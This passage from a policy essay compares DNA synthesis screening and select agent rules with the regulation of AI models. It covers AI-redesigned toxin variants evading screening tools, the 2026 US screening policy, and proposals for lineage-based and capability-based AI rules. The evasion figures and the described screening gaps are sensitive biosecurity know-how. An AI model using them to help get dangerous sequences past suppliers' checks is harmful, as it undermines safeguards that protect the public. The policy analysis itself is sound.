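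At first, the tools failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. The developers updated the software over several months, but about 3 per cent of the potentially dangerous sequences still got through. Before publishing, the team had warned the industry's consortium and federal biosecurity experts. It gave control of the most sensitive data to an independent body that vets anyone who asks for it.

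The team never made the proteins, which is an important limit of the study. Instead, they used another AI model to predict how each variant would fold, and treated variants shaped like the original as more likely to work. But a protein can have nearly the right shape and still do nothing, so some of the sequences the tools missed may have been harmless. The results measure how well software recognises redesigned sequences, which is only one step towards knowing how much danger those sequences add.

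In *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this point in the laboratory with safe proteins. They found that design models in common use in early 2024 could not yet reliably rewrite a given protein. This result is reassuring about the original study, but much less so about today's models.

More recent evidence is somewhat encouraging. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues gave the four updated screening tools a harder version of the test (*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). Two performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The team concludes that updated screening is effective against widely used protein design tools for now. It also expects sequence matching to become less effective as design tools improve, and to stop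 working against proteins that function like a known toxin but hardly resemble it.

Horvitz wants screening to consider what a sequence does as well as how it looks. That would turn a lineage test into a capability test, which is difficult because, as in AI, someone has to predict a dangerous ability without creating the danger. Wittmann and colleagues write that no function-based screening tool is ready for routine use. When a sequence alone reveals too little, they think a screener will probably need to know who the customer is and what else they have ordered.

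### What screening flags needlessly

Screening by origin also flags harmless orders, because a dangerous bacterium shares many ordinary genes with its harmless relatives. A gene for digesting sugar, for example, is no more dangerous for having come from the plague bacterium. *Beyond sequence similarity*, an article on screening by function, describes how tools flag harmless sequences from regulated organisms and miss hazardous ones that look unfamiliar.

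American guidance has tried to correct this with exceptions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that under the government's 2024 screening framework, a sequence from a regulated organism did not count as concerning if an unregulated organism had an identical one. A supplier could also exempt sequences with no known link to disease or toxicity.

Widening the definition creates more work. In *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening*, the number of flagged sequences rose 4.5-fold when software also flagged worrying sequences from outside the select agent list. Each flag can require a trained person to look at the order, so a DNA company can run short of qualified reviewers, just as an AI regulator can.

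On 5 November 2026, the US government also published a national policy on DNA screening. Researchers with federal funding will be allowed to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA-making machines only from suppliers that check both the order and the customer. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* gives the deadlines as 13 July 2027 for DNA and 11 October 2027 for the machines. Older requirements from the National Institutes of Health apply until then.

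The government places a duty on buyers in order to change how sellers behave. Hadfield proposes the same approach for a register of AI models. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may also adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

But a buyer without federal money has no such duty. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the duty to everyone else. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) quotes the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall, in Chinese, as saying that the policy leaves out machines already in laboratories and that scientists can alter organisms in many ways without ordering new DNA. The biologist Kevin Esvelt still welcomes the policy and hopes that suppliers will screen all their customers because they must screen some.

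### Where the comparison with AI fails

Because organisms reproduce, a virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread around the world without anybody's help, so a government can justify banning an experiment that has only a small chance of going wrong. A copy of Alder does nothing until someone runs it. But anyone can copy a model perfectly in minutes, whereas growing and handling a pathogen takes equipment and practice. These differences make accidents a stronger reason for bans in biology and make containment after release much harder for AI.

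Biosafety regulators also have places to inspect. A little over 200 laboratories and other organisations are registered to work with select agents. They have locked rooms, staff lists and freezers whose contents an inspector can count. Officials could supervise the handful of frontier AI companies in a similar way, but not everyone who downloads an open-weight model.

The lists rest on long experience. Scientists have studied the anthrax bacterium since the nineteenth century, and doctors have centuries of records of what smallpox does to people. An AI model may be obsolete within a year of its release, so a list of dangerous models by name would soon be out of date, and evaluators would have little time to establish that it named the right ones.

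AI is easier to regulate in one respect, because models are easier to test. Evaluators can test a model thousands of times at modest cost, and every exact copy has the same weights. Biological rules rely heavily on expected effects, partly because testing whether a modified virus spreads among people would be unethical or extremely dangerous. The virus may also mutate while biologists study it. AI legislators can ask for measurements much more often, at least for hacking.

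### What carries over

The select agent rules on weakened strains would work well for AI models, because they concern evidence and make sense for anything that people can copy and alter. A law could presume that a modified model is as dangerous as its parent, exempt it if the modifier shows otherwise, and cancel the exemption if a later change undoes the reason for it. Suppose a developer removed Alder's knowledge of viruses and obtained an exemption for the modified model. If a company then put the knowledge back, the exemption would end, even if the company used only 0.01 per cent of Alder's original compute.

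The ricin variants show why a rule should not rely on descent alone, since two scientists needed only free software to find the gap. Distillation leaves a similar gap in AI, so a lineage rule also needs a test of what the model can do.

Rules based on expected results also need a duty to stop when the results are surprising. Neither the Australian mousepox team nor the virology company in case 2 set out to make anything dangerous, so asking the company in advance whether its model will be dangerous would achieve little. This is another reason for a short test after training. A regulator could also check a sample of the companies that reported nothing. Both the test and the checks would cost far less for a model than for a virus.

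The history of American research policy suggests keeping some kind of list even when the legal test is broader. The 2012 list missed coronaviruses, but the projects suspended in 2025 suggest that leaving researchers with little except general wording can disrupt research. An AI law could define dangerous capability broadly and publish examples of what is definitely covered and what is definitely not. Training a model on potato viruses could be listed as not covered if tests supported that.

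DNA screening also works regardless of which model somebody used. A person helped by Alder, a distilled copy or a textbook may have to order the same material, and the supplier can refuse without knowing anything about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences at points like this. They have a good case for biology, although the remaining gaps in screening are a reason to keep testing models too. Hacking has no equivalent supplier. The agent in case 4 needs only a computer and a network connection, so either a rule has to apply to the agent or its maker, or the people it might attack have to defend themselves.
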